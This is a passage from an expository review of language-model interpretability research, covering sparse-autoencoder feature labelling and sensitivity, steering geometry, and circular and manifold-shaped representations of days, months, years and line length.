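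| Rotation or reflection, scaling by one overall factor, plus a shift | Also angles between difference vectors, and nearest neighbours | Lengths |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Also lengths and distances | The coordinates themselves |

Yao and colleagues agree that the angles in a trained network are facts about that network, since training produces one particular set of weights. But they are facts about those weights, not about the function the weights compute, and anyone who wants to generalise has to show that the angles recur across training runs. Yao and colleagues also suggest that the dispute over hierarchy becomes clearer once both sides ask which inner product makes the concepts orthogonal. That settles only part of the dispute, because the nonsense categories passed under the same inner product that the theory uses.

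A more principled option is to measure distance by its effect on what the network does. For the keys in an attention head, Yao and colleagues propose the average squared change in the score when one key replaces another, taken over the queries that the model actually produces:

*d*(*k*₁, *k*₂)² = average of (*qᵀ*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))².

Rewriting the queries and keys leaves every score as it was, so it leaves this distance as it was too.

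Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to context vectors in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*. They treat two contexts as close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next word, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far one set of probabilities departs from the other. The divergence stays the same when the coordinates change, because the probabilities do not change.

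This geometry comes with a second way to describe each context. Instead of λ, we can use the average of the output vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

φ(λ) = the sum over all words of P(*y* | λ) γ(*y*).

If a probability of 0.1 moves from "king" to "queen", φ changes by exactly 0.1 × (γ("queen") − γ("king")), so differences between output vectors are natural displacements of φ. The weights of a probe that reads λ also belong in the same space as φ. The researchers call the usual practice of adding these weights to λ a "type mismatch".

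They propose adding the probe's weights to φ and finding the context vector that corresponds to the result, a method they call dual steering. They prove that if a context vector produces a given probe reading with the smallest possible divergence from the original distribution, dual steering leads to it. After "He is my", ideal steering from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. In a test on Gemma-3-4B, the researchers steered verbs towards the third person in a text about the cost to taxpayers that ended with "to build and". Ordinary steering gave much of the probability to the irrelevant word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The method still needs a good probe, and the theory applies directly only where a softmax turns vectors into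 probabilities.

The two descriptions can differ on what lies between two points. The researchers tested the phrases "a black dog" and "a white dog" in a model that matches text to images. Halfway along the straight line between the two context vectors, the model gave the highest probability to a picture of a black-and-white dog. Halfway between the two values of φ, it divided the probability between pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs.

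## Naming features from examples, neighbours and output words

When researchers use word pairs or differences between averages, they choose a concept and then look for its direction. Training a sparse autoencoder instead produces thousands or even millions of unnamed directions, called dictionary elements, and researchers then have to work out which concept, if any, each one represents. Most begin with the texts that activate an element. A label based on those texts alone is often too broad or too narrow, and comparing the element with its alternatives can expose the error.

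### From direction to label

Reading examples for a million elements by hand would take too long, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline in which language models read the examples. They ran 10 million tokens of text through Google's Gemma 2 9B and recorded where each of about 131,000 dictionary elements per layer was active. On average, 15% of the elements were never active in this sample, so they had no examples to label them from.

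The paper illustrates the procedure with an element that was active in phrases such as "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". A second language model, the explainer, receives 40 such 32-token excerpts, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The label it proposed for this element describes words for movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

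Paulo and colleagues then test the label on new text. In a test they call detection, a scoring model reads the label and five excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the element. In the illustration, it picked "We needed to go back to", a phrase about the term "regression" and another about game species that "were driven" somewhere. It rejected fragments about a baritone and about students. In a second test, called fuzzing, they mark particular tokens in each excerpt and ask the scoring model whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the element.

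Some labels score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One element was active on the verb in sentences such as "This is needed because", and the explainer described it as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scoring model could identify the marked verbs. It scored only 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5, because linking verbs are very common and most sentences that contain one do not activate the element.

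Across a test set of more than 500 elements, the median detection score was 0.74. Labels assigned at random scored 0.51, and labels for an untrained autoencoder scored 0.54. The labels are therefore informative, but a typical one still misclassifies about a quarter of the excerpts when half of them activate the element.

The choice of examples also affects the label. When the explainer was given only the strongest examples for one element, its label described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When it was given examples from the whole range of strengths, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The element seems to respond partly to a string of letters, which was not apparent from the strongest examples alone. For another element, the strongest examples produced a label about food and leftovers that scored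 0.89, but the full range produced a vague description of prepositions and articles that scored 0.54.

### Near misses and neighbouring elements

Most elements are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so a randomly chosen inactive passage usually has nothing to do with the label. Suppose an element is active only on passages about dogs, but the explainer labels it "animals". We test the label on 100 passages that activate the element and 100 random ones, one of which mentions a horse. A scoring model that follows the label accepts all the dog passages and the horse passage, so it is right 199 times out of 200. If we replace the random passages with 100 about cats and horses, the model accepts all 200 passages and is right only half the time. The label "dogs" would get a perfect score on both tests.

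EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes random counterexamples as a weak signal for precision, the share of texts fitting a label that activate the element. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their elements become more specific, because a label then has to rule out closer alternatives.

Those alternatives can come from the dictionary. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding the elements whose directions have the highest cosine similarity to that of the element being labelled, and using the texts that activate these neighbours as counterexamples. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels did not distinguish between highly similar elements. In the dog example, one neighbour might be active on cats and another on horses. Comparing the three lists of passages would show that the label "animals" fits all three elements and so does not distinguish them.

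Before using a passage that activates a neighbouring element as a counterexample, researchers have to check that it leaves the element they are labelling inactive. A passage about a dog chasing a cat, for example, might activate both elements, in which case it is not a counterexample for either. The list of neighbours also depends on the choice of inner product, but a passage that activates only one of the two elements is a valid counterexample however researchers found it.

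### What the direction does to the output

A researcher can also label a feature by strengthening it and seeing which words the model becomes more likely to produce. At the model's last step, softmax converts word scores into probabilities, so the effect can be calculated directly. If adding the feature's direction to the context vector raises the score of "reputation" by 2 and leaves the score of "river" unchanged, the probability of "reputation" relative to "river" grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so this kind of label always depends on a comparison with other words.

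For elements in earlier layers, later layers transform the direction before it reaches the output, so researchers have to run the model to see the effect. Paulo and colleagues did this at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and found an element that made the model produce words associated with reputation. It was active in contexts where such words were likely to come next. Those contexts were much harder to describe than the effect on the output, and the label based on them had a detection score of only 0.6.

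To test labels for such effects, they generate one text normally and another with the element strengthened. A scoring model then calculates how probable the label is after each text. The intervention score is

*S* = average of [log P(label | altered text) − log P(label | normal text)].

If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after a normal text and 1 in 100 after an altered one, that pair adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the score. A very strong intervention could score highly by making the model repeat a few words, which would be easy to label but not informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal and altered next-word probabilities.

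Labels for trained elements scored higher than labels for random ones. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so elements that were hard to label from their inputs tended to be a little easier to label from their effects. A low detection score therefore shows that this description of an element's inputs is poor, but the element may still have a describable role.

### A label that looks right alone

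Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and highlighted a feature that it associated with brain sciences. The passages that activated the feature mostly discussed neuroscience or academic research on brains and minds, so the label looked right. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of preliminary research notes, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested the reverse. They collected passages about brain sciences and checked whether the feature was active.

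The feature was usually inactive on passages about neuroscience. One passage was about axons growing through scar tissue and the proteins that might inhibit that growth. Claude gave it the highest possible rating for relevance to neuroscience, but the feature was inactive on every token. The researchers then looked at which other features were active where this one was not. One tended to be active very close to the word "brain", often where the original feature was inactive. Another, which responded to more of the neuroscience passages than any other feature, seemed to represent descriptions of experimental methods in studies of human subjects.

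The label "brain sciences" is too broad for the highlighted element, which covers only part of that topic while other elements cover other parts. To find a more precise label, researchers would need to compare the passages that activate the element with the neuroscience passages that do not. The axon passage alone is not enough, because the element might be inactive there due to the molecular detail, the writing style or something else.

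The researchers describe the problem with two measures:

- specificity is the probability that the concept is present, given that the element is active;
- sensitivity is the probability that the element is active, given that the concept is present.

Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 passages discuss neuroscience. An element is active on ten passages, nine of which are among those 50. Its specificity is 9/10, or 90%, but its sensitivity is only 9/50, or 18%. Someone who read the ten passages would see a nearly perfect neuroscience element, because the 41 that it missed would not be on the list. (Statisticians usually call the first measure precision and reserve "specificity" for the probability that a detector stays silent when the concept is absent.)

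An element labelled "harmful requests" might be active only on harmful requests and still be inactive on most of them. A researcher could study the requests that activate it, but could not use it alone to monitor a model or assume that it shows how the model handles harmful requests in general.

### Two measurements of sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, Turner, Jermyn and Batson needed a large sample of text in which they knew whether each concept was present. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how relevant each of four concepts with highlighted elements was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens. Different versions of Claude largely agreed on the ratings, and the researchers' spot checks supported them. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to study, which left brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions.

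An element counted as detecting the concept if it was active anywhere in the snippet. Even by this generous standard, all three highlighted elements missed most of the snippets that Claude rated 9 or 10. They ranked between roughly the top 0.1% and the top 10% of the dictionary for sensitivity, so many other elements did better. But more sensitive elements did not necessarily match the concept better, and the one that responded to most transit snippets was hard to interpret. The best result came from an element for the history of tourist attractions, which was active in every snippet rated at least 9 for that topic, but not in every lower-rated one.

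Anthropic had earlier found a family of elements in a one-layer model that responded to Arabic script, with different members covering different cases of the definite article. In the 2024 check, the 50 elements that responded most often to each concept were active on visibly different groups of snippets, which suggests a similar division. The researchers could not fully explain the misses this way, and they leave open whether the dictionary failed to capture part of what the model had learned.

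An element may have low sensitivity in this test because its label is too broad, or because the element is unreliable even on the narrow kind of text it represents. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two causes by leaving out the label. They gave 15 passages that activated an element to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten new ones like them. For an element active on mentions of watermelon, the model might write about an eating competition or the ingredients of a sorbet. The element's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

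Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the one million elements in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. They removed elements with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. Most of the 2,061 remaining elements had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable elements have poor sensitivity. This is a real problem, but it affected only a small share of the elements with high-scoring labels.

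The failures could have come from bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini, so the researchers ran a blinded check. Human judges compared 62 generated passages that had failed to activate an element with examples that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Only one failed passage seemed unrelated. The elements therefore failed to activate on text that people could not tell apart from the text that did activate them.

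The two studies' findings can be reconciled because Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested elements against broad topics, while Tian and colleagues tested them against close copies of the elements' own examples. If elements respond reliably to close copies but miss most of a topic, their labels are probably too broad. This comparison is only suggestive, since the studies used different models and dictionaries, and Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of the elements they sampled.

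Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 elements to 0.85–0.87 in those of one million, and the trend held across seven autoencoder designs. Researchers had already seen elements split into narrower ones as dictionaries grow, and a specific element can take over some of a general element's examples. Surprisingly, an element's sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.06 with its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour. A list of neighbours can help someone write a better label, but having close neighbours is not a sign that an element will miss relevant text.

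### The layout of meanings

Using neighbours to refine labels makes most sense if nearby directions have related meanings. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested this against a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. About 24 people rated each word on each scale, and the researchers used 32 of the scales.

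They looked for the same structure in the middle layers of two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They computed a vector for each word, such as "army", by averaging the activations from four prompts that asked about the word or defined it. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences between the two vectors in each pair to get a direction. The projection of a word's vector onto this direction is the model's equivalent of a human rating. These projections correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

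The angles between the scales also matched the survey. If people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as soft, the directions for the two scales point partly the same way. The first three principal components of the 32 directions explained more than 45% of their variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the directions were all orthogonal and equally long. Psychologists have long found that three dimensions (good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive) summarise much of how people rate words. The models' three-dimensional subspace closely matched the one in the survey, although only the first component, good–bad, matched well on its own.

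This layout affects steering. The researchers changed a word's activation *w* to

*w′* = *w* + 0.33‖*w*‖*f*,

where *f* is the unit vector for one scale. If *g* is the unit vector for another, the projection onto *g* changes by 0.33‖*w*‖ times the cosine between *f* and *g*. With an activation of length 30 and a cosine of 0.4, a step of about 10 towards "beautiful" is also a step of about 4 towards "soft". When they then asked the model whether it associated the word more with "soft" or "hard", its answers shifted in proportion to the cosine between the scales. The formula does not guarantee this result, because the later layers could have ignored or corrected the sideways movement.

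Spillover complicates labels based on output words. If strengthening a direction makes the model describe a piano as soft, the direction might represent softness, or it might represent beauty and lie near the direction for softness. To tell which, researchers need to compare the size of the effect on several scales.

These results don't directly cover sparse autoencoder features, because Kozlowski and Boutyline built their directions from antonyms rather than taking them from a learned dictionary. Some of the overlap may also come from the antonyms themselves, since pairs such as "beautiful" and "ugly" differ in how positive they are as well as in the appearance they describe. The match with the survey is still hard to attribute to chance, and it gives researchers a reason to record a dictionary element's angles to related directions along with its label.

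### Whether people find dictionary elements easier to interpret

This work assumes that dictionary elements are better candidates for labels than single neurons. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption with people and images in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. The 2026 revision reports 16,835 responses from 481 participants in three experiments, two on the image classifier ResNet50 and one on an older network, VGG16.

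On each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary element, and nine contrasting images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. The choice should have been easy if the images in that set shared a clear visual pattern. Participants who saw images for dictionary elements did better in all three experiments, and their advantage was greater in deeper layers. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when dictionary elements were compared. Comparing neurons had hidden the difference because ResNet50's neurons mixed more patterns together.

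The researchers learned the elements with non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates activations as sums of directions with no negative entries. For each neuron, they used the 300 images that activated it most to learn ten elements, then kept the one that was most often the strongest on those images. This is a reasonable way to match elements with neurons, but it selects the dominant pattern from each neuron's own examples, so some improvement was likely. The result supports directions over neurons more clearly than any particular large dictionary.

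A participant can also choose the right image without noticing what the neuron responds to. If the neuron responds to fish scales and the contrasting images show dogs, recognising the fish is enough. One of the three experiments used contrasting images from more closely related categories to reduce this problem. The neurons' disadvantage was slightly larger in that experiment, but in the original preprint the change was not statistically significant.

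*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, measured how well people could do by elimination. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which give little information about the neuron. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by working out from the contrasting images what the neuron did not represent. An earlier study had reported scores of 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet50 and about 26 for the transformer, which puts the transformer ahead. Nobody has reported equivalent baselines for neurons and dictionary elements in the same network, so the size of the dictionary elements' advantage over neurons is uncertain.

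Contrasting images can therefore inflate a score as well as make a label more precise. When the alternatives are too different, people can answer correctly while knowing only roughly what the unit represents, just as the label "animals" passed the test with random passages.

The researchers designed tasks without answer options, so participants could not succeed by elimination. Participants saw examples for an element from a sparse autoencoder, then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active or described it in their own words. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Random clicking would score about 50, and median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs. People could evidently learn something about these elements from the examples, although the study did not include single neurons for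 comparison.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since participants felt surest about their descriptions of DINOv2's elements but were worst at predicting where those elements would be active. Their descriptions of these elements also agreed with each other least. Models whose similarities between broad categories were closer to human judgments tended to have more interpretable elements, with a correlation of 0.84 for the clicking task. That correlation rests on only six models and is one of many that the researchers calculated, so the idea that human-like category similarities make elements easier to name needs further testing and does not yet have good evidence.

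## Features with a range of values: lines, circles and curved surfaces

Labels such as "dogs" suit features that are either present in a passage or absent from it. Days of the week are harder to describe this way. A network could give each day its own direction, but if the seven directions were all perpendicular, Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to Friday. It could instead place the days along a single direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Tuesday would then lie between Monday and Wednesday, but Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends of the line, although they are consecutive. A circle, which needs two dimensions, keeps every day next to its neighbours.

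A straight line isn't enough to represent years, even though they don't repeat, because a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily along it. With a threshold, the sum can separate early years from late ones, but it can't pick out the 1950s. A hundred separate directions would solve that problem, but they would use far more of the space and lose the order of the years. Colours vary in saturation and lightness as well as in hue, which goes around the colour wheel and returns to red.

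### Rays and manifolds

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah revises the account of linear representation he co-wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Toy Models* claimed that every feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly, meaning that the vectors of two features add when both are present, and that a feature's vector grows longer without turning as the feature becomes more intense. Olah considers linearity much more important than one-dimensionality. Most interpretability work can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but if representations aren't linear in this sense, researchers would have to reopen basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

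A multidimensional feature can still behave linearly. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle around the origin. The more a text has to do with Tuesday, the longer the vector its activation includes in the direction of Tuesday's point. These vectors form a ray, and each of the other days has its own ray, so a vector's direction represents the day and its length represents the intensity. As the intensity falls to zero, the whole circle shrinks to the origin.

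Probes and steering vectors can work on features of this kind because each value has its own ray. A researcher interested only in Tuesday can treat Tuesday's ray as a one-dimensional feature. But no ray is special, and a continuous circle has infinitely many, so a list that counted each ray as a feature would be endless.

We could also describe a position in the circle's plane with two coordinates, and treat the coordinates as two one-dimensional features that always occur together. Olah thinks any multidimensional feature can probably be described in some such way, but suggests that continuity could make it more natural to speak of one feature than of several. If the network places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the two days also has a meaning, which is some evidence for a single feature. He leaves open whether a manifold might also have its own natural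 coordinates.

### What makes a feature irreducible

Olah wrote his note in response to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a statistical way to decide. Engels and colleagues look at the cloud of points that a feature produces over many texts, counting only texts on which it is active. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if we can shift and rotate the axes so that the cloud splits in one of two ways:

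- It is separable if the coordinates divide into two groups, *a* and *b*, that are statistically independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*).
- It is a mixture if the points divide into sets that never occur together, at least one of which varies in fewer dimensions than the whole.

The latitude and longitude of places form a separable feature if knowing one tells us nothing about the other. An example of a mixture is a code for dog breeds that gives each breed its own direction and uses one direction at a time. A feature is irreducible if no shift or rotation makes it separable or a mixture.

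Real data never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a cloud comes. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two groups of coordinates over all rotations:

*S* = min *I*(*a*; *b*),  where *I*(*a*; *b*) = the sum of *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))].

Mutual information is zero when the coordinates are independent, so a low index means that the feature is easy to separate. Mutual information also depends on how the points are rotated. For example, if four equally common points lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), knowing the first coordinate doesn't help predict the second, so the mutual information is zero. If we rotate the square by 45 degrees, the points lie on the axes, and a nonzero first coordinate means that the second must be zero. The mutual information is now 1 bit, although the shape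 is the same. Taking the minimum over rotations gives the correct value of zero.

When seven equally common days are evenly spaced on a circle, their two coordinates remain dependent at every rotation. But if a network placed four equally common seasons at the corners of a square, the definition would count them as two independent yes-or-no features, even though the seasons form a cycle just as the days do.

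The mixture index *M* is the largest share of the points *f* that fall in a narrow band around some line (or, in more dimensions, around some flat surface). A point is in the band if

|*v*ᵀ*f* + *c*| < ε × (the root mean square of *v*ᵀ*f* + *c* over all points),

where *v* and *c* set the band's angle and position. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. If half the points lie on one line and half on another that crosses it, a band along either line catches at least half of them. With seven equally common days on a circle, a band this narrow catches at most two, or 29%. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

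Engels and colleagues revise the superposition hypothesis to include features with more than one dimension. An activation is still a sum of many rarely active features, but each term is *V*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix *V*ᵢ span the feature's own small subspace. Different features' subspaces are nearly orthogonal. They prove that the number of such subspaces can still grow exponentially with the size of the layer. In their construction, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square of the subspaces' dimension, so it is a quarter as large for two-dimensional features as for one-dimensional ones. Their upper bound is far higher, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two.

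### Searching a dictionary for circles

A sparse autoencoder tends to cover a circle with several dictionary elements whose directions are close together. Engels and colleagues therefore group a dictionary's elements by cosine similarity. For each group, they take the activations on which at least one of its elements is active and rebuild them from that group's elements alone. They then plot the rebuilt points along their principal components, or calculate the two indices.

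They applied this to about 25,000 elements from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, which they sorted into 1,000 groups. They inspected roughly half of the groups by eye and found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component represented intensity, so the overall shape was closer to a cone, as we would expect from Olah's rays.

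For Mistral 7B, a larger model, the researchers linked each of 65,536 elements to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. This produced about 2,700 groups, and they inspected about 2,000 of them. The days and months again formed circles. Words for the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January, so positions between neighbouring days and between neighbouring months also had meanings.

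The three groups from GPT-2 ranked 9th (days), 28th (months) and 15th (years) out of 1,000 on a score that combined the two indices. The researchers had already picked these groups out by eye, so the rankings are more a check on the indices than an independent discovery. The circles refute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but the search found few other interpretable multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether the method misses them.

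### Three days after Friday

A circle may show up in a plot without affecting what the model does. To test whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every day and every interval from one to seven days. They did the same with months.

If we number Monday 0 and Sunday 6, day α lies on a circle of radius 1 at

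(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)).

Friday is day 4, four sevenths of the way around, at about (−0.90, −0.43). To add three days, we rotate by three sevenths of a circle, or about 154 degrees. The cosine of that angle is −0.90 and the sine is 0.43, so the usual formulas for a rotation give

first coordinate: (−0.90)(−0.90) − (−0.43)(0.43) ≈ 1,

second coordinate: (−0.43)(−0.90) + (−0.90)(0.43) = 0.

The point (1, 0) is Monday, which is the right answer. The rotation wraps around to 0 automatically, whereas on a line, 4 + 3 = 7 would run past Sunday and a separate step would have to bring it back to 0.

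On this question, Mistral 7B answered Monday and Llama 3 8B answered Tuesday. Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions right, and Llama got 29. They did much better on the 144 questions about months, where Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 got 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, although it has circles for both days and months, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic. Mistral and Llama also failed when the same kind of problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

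The researchers then changed the day inside the model by fitting a linear map from the five leading principal components of the activations to the ideal circle, and using it to replace the starting day's position with another day's. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts, because the model might hold backup copies of the day elsewhere. In the early layers, this intervention shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The intervention usually worked better than replacing all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. Its effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

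The plane they found by clustering worked nearly as well. They measured success by how far the new answer's score exceeded the old one's. At layer 8 of Mistral, this difference was 2.01 with the clustered plane and 2.58 with a circle fitted directly to the prompts. When they used both at layer 6 without refitting, the clustered plane still gave 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect. The clustering used no weekday arithmetic, so this is good evidence that it found something the model relies on.

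These interventions show that the circle is enough to determine the day, but the model may also rely on other information in normal use, since the researchers had averaged away everything else. How the model does the addition is also uncertain. In later layers of Mistral, Engels and colleagues subtracted whatever depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggest that the model may use a trigonometric method, as some small networks trained on modular arithmetic do. The worked example above shows how such a method would reach Monday, but nobody has traced those steps in Mistral.

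Two further tests bear on Olah's question about continuity. In the first, the researchers placed the day at positions all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and the results implied that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. This doesn't settle the question, because the answer would depend on the angle in the same way if the later layers compared the position with seven fixed directions and chose the best match. In the second, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday" and "very early on Monday". The late phrase moved the activation towards Tuesday and the early one moved it towards Sunday. This test is close to the "midnight on Tuesday" one and favours a single continuous feature, at least in Mistral.

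### A concept as a set of values with distances

A circle gives the order of the days, but researchers also want to know what the distances between points mean. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proposes a general theory. It describes a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values and a distance between any two of them. The paper calls this space the feature, but the space describes what the network represents, not the structure in activation space. A concept that is only present or absent has a single value. The values of a hierarchical concept are separate points, with distances measured along a tree. The dates of the year lie on a circle, where 31 December is one day from 1 January.

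When a concept is present in an input *x*, it contributes ρ(*x*)*v*(*x*) to the activation, where ρ(*x*) is the concept's strength and *v*(*x*) is a vector of length 1 whose direction depends on the concept's value. The ordinary linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which *v* always points the same way.

Modell and colleagues first assume continuous correspondence, meaning that each value *z* has a different direction φ(*z*) and a small change in the value makes only a small change in the direction. If the set of values also meets a technical condition, the manifold in activation space has the same topology as the concept. A range of years becomes a curve with two ends, for example, and a cycle of dates becomes a loop. The curve may still bend and stretch in any way that doesn't tear it or join it to itself.

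Bending such curves into extra dimensions is useful because each added dimension lets the next layer compute more functions of the year in a single step. For example, if a network placed each year at (*z*, *z*²), with *z* running from 0 to 1 over the century, *z* − *z*² would be largest at *z* = 0.5, so a single threshold could pick out the middle years, which is impossible when the years lie on a straight line.

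The second assumption connects the curve to distance. For values that are close together, the cosine similarity between their directions must depend only on the distance *d* between them, and must fall as that distance grows:

cos(φ(*z*), φ(*z′*)) = *g*(*d*(*z*, *z′*)²), with *g′*(0) < 0.

The researchers prove that lengths along the manifold are then proportional to lengths in the concept. For two vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice their cosine. When *d* is small, *g*(*d*²) is about 1 + *g′*(0)*d*², so

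‖φ(*z*) − φ(*z′*)‖² ≈ −2*g′*(0)*d*².

A small step of length *d* in the concept therefore becomes a step of length √(−2*g′*(0)) × *d* in activation space. We can divide any path into small steps of this kind and add them up, which gives

length along the manifold = √(−2*g′*(0)) × length in the concept.

Suppose a network represents the time of the week on a circle of radius 1. The cosine between two times *d* days apart is cos(2π*d*/7), which is about 1 − (2π/7)²*d*²/2 for small *d*. The constant relating distance along the circle to days is therefore 2π/7, or about 0.90. Noon on Monday and noon on Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle, three times the distance for one day. In a straight line, times three days apart are separated by 1.95 and times one day apart by 0.87, a ratio of 2.2. Distances along the curve therefore recover the concept's own scale, whereas straight-line distances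 understate how far apart distant values are.

The theorem doesn't apply to values that are isolated points, because there is no path between them. It also uses the ordinary cosine, so its result depends on the choice of inner product.

### Years, dates and colours

To test the theory, Modell and colleagues used the activations for twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues had extracted from GPT-2, along with vectors for dates and colour names from an OpenAI model that turns text into 3,072-dimensional vectors. They linked each point to its nearest neighbours and estimated distances along the manifold from the lengths of the shortest routes through these links.

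The years were almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position along the curve. But they were not evenly spaced. Recent years were further apart than early ones, so the researchers tried a different scale, placing each year at

log(2019 − year).

This scale measures how long before GPT-2's release in 2019 each year was. The gap between 1998 and 1999 is log(21/20), or 0.049, and the gap between 1900 and 1901 is log(119/118), or 0.0084, about a sixth as large. Distances along the manifold now had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on this scale. Both scales put the years in the same order, so only the distances could distinguish them.

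The fit is striking, but the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after seeing an evenly spaced one fail, and they also chose its starting point. A stronger test would fix the formula in advance and apply it to a model with a different release date.

For dates, Modell and colleagues kept the circle they had first proposed, and the correlation was 0.97. Cosine similarity stopped tracking distance for dates that were far apart. The theory allows this because its assumption covers only nearby values. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel, but the researchers call the match with equal distances around the wheel only weakly plausible.

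These fits depend on choices about what to measure. For dates and colours, the simple circles matched only after the researchers had reduced the vectors to their first few principal components, and the other components often had clear structure of their own. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of the shape. The days and months from Mistral look like circles in such a plot, but when Modell and colleagues added a third dimension, the curves wove up and down through it. Estimates of distance along a curve can also be wrong, because a single false link between distant points creates a shortcut. The researchers say that such links often have to be removed by hand.

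The most important limit is that a person has to propose the metric. Modell and colleagues had good guesses for dates and hues, but they point out that there is no obvious place to start for a concept such as emotion. They suggest that the metric might be learned from the data, but they don't know how to do this in a form that people could interpret. For now, researchers can use the theory to test whether a network represents a proposed set of distances, but not to discover those distances.

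### Counting characters in a line

The clearest case of a model using positions on a curve comes from predicting line breaks. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a language model that predicts their text has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens rather than characters, so it must work out how many characters the line has so far. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

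Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. A linear probe also predicted the count very well (*R*² = 0.985). A probe can predict the count from such a shape because height along a helix rises with the count, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model represents the count along a straight line or a coiled curve.

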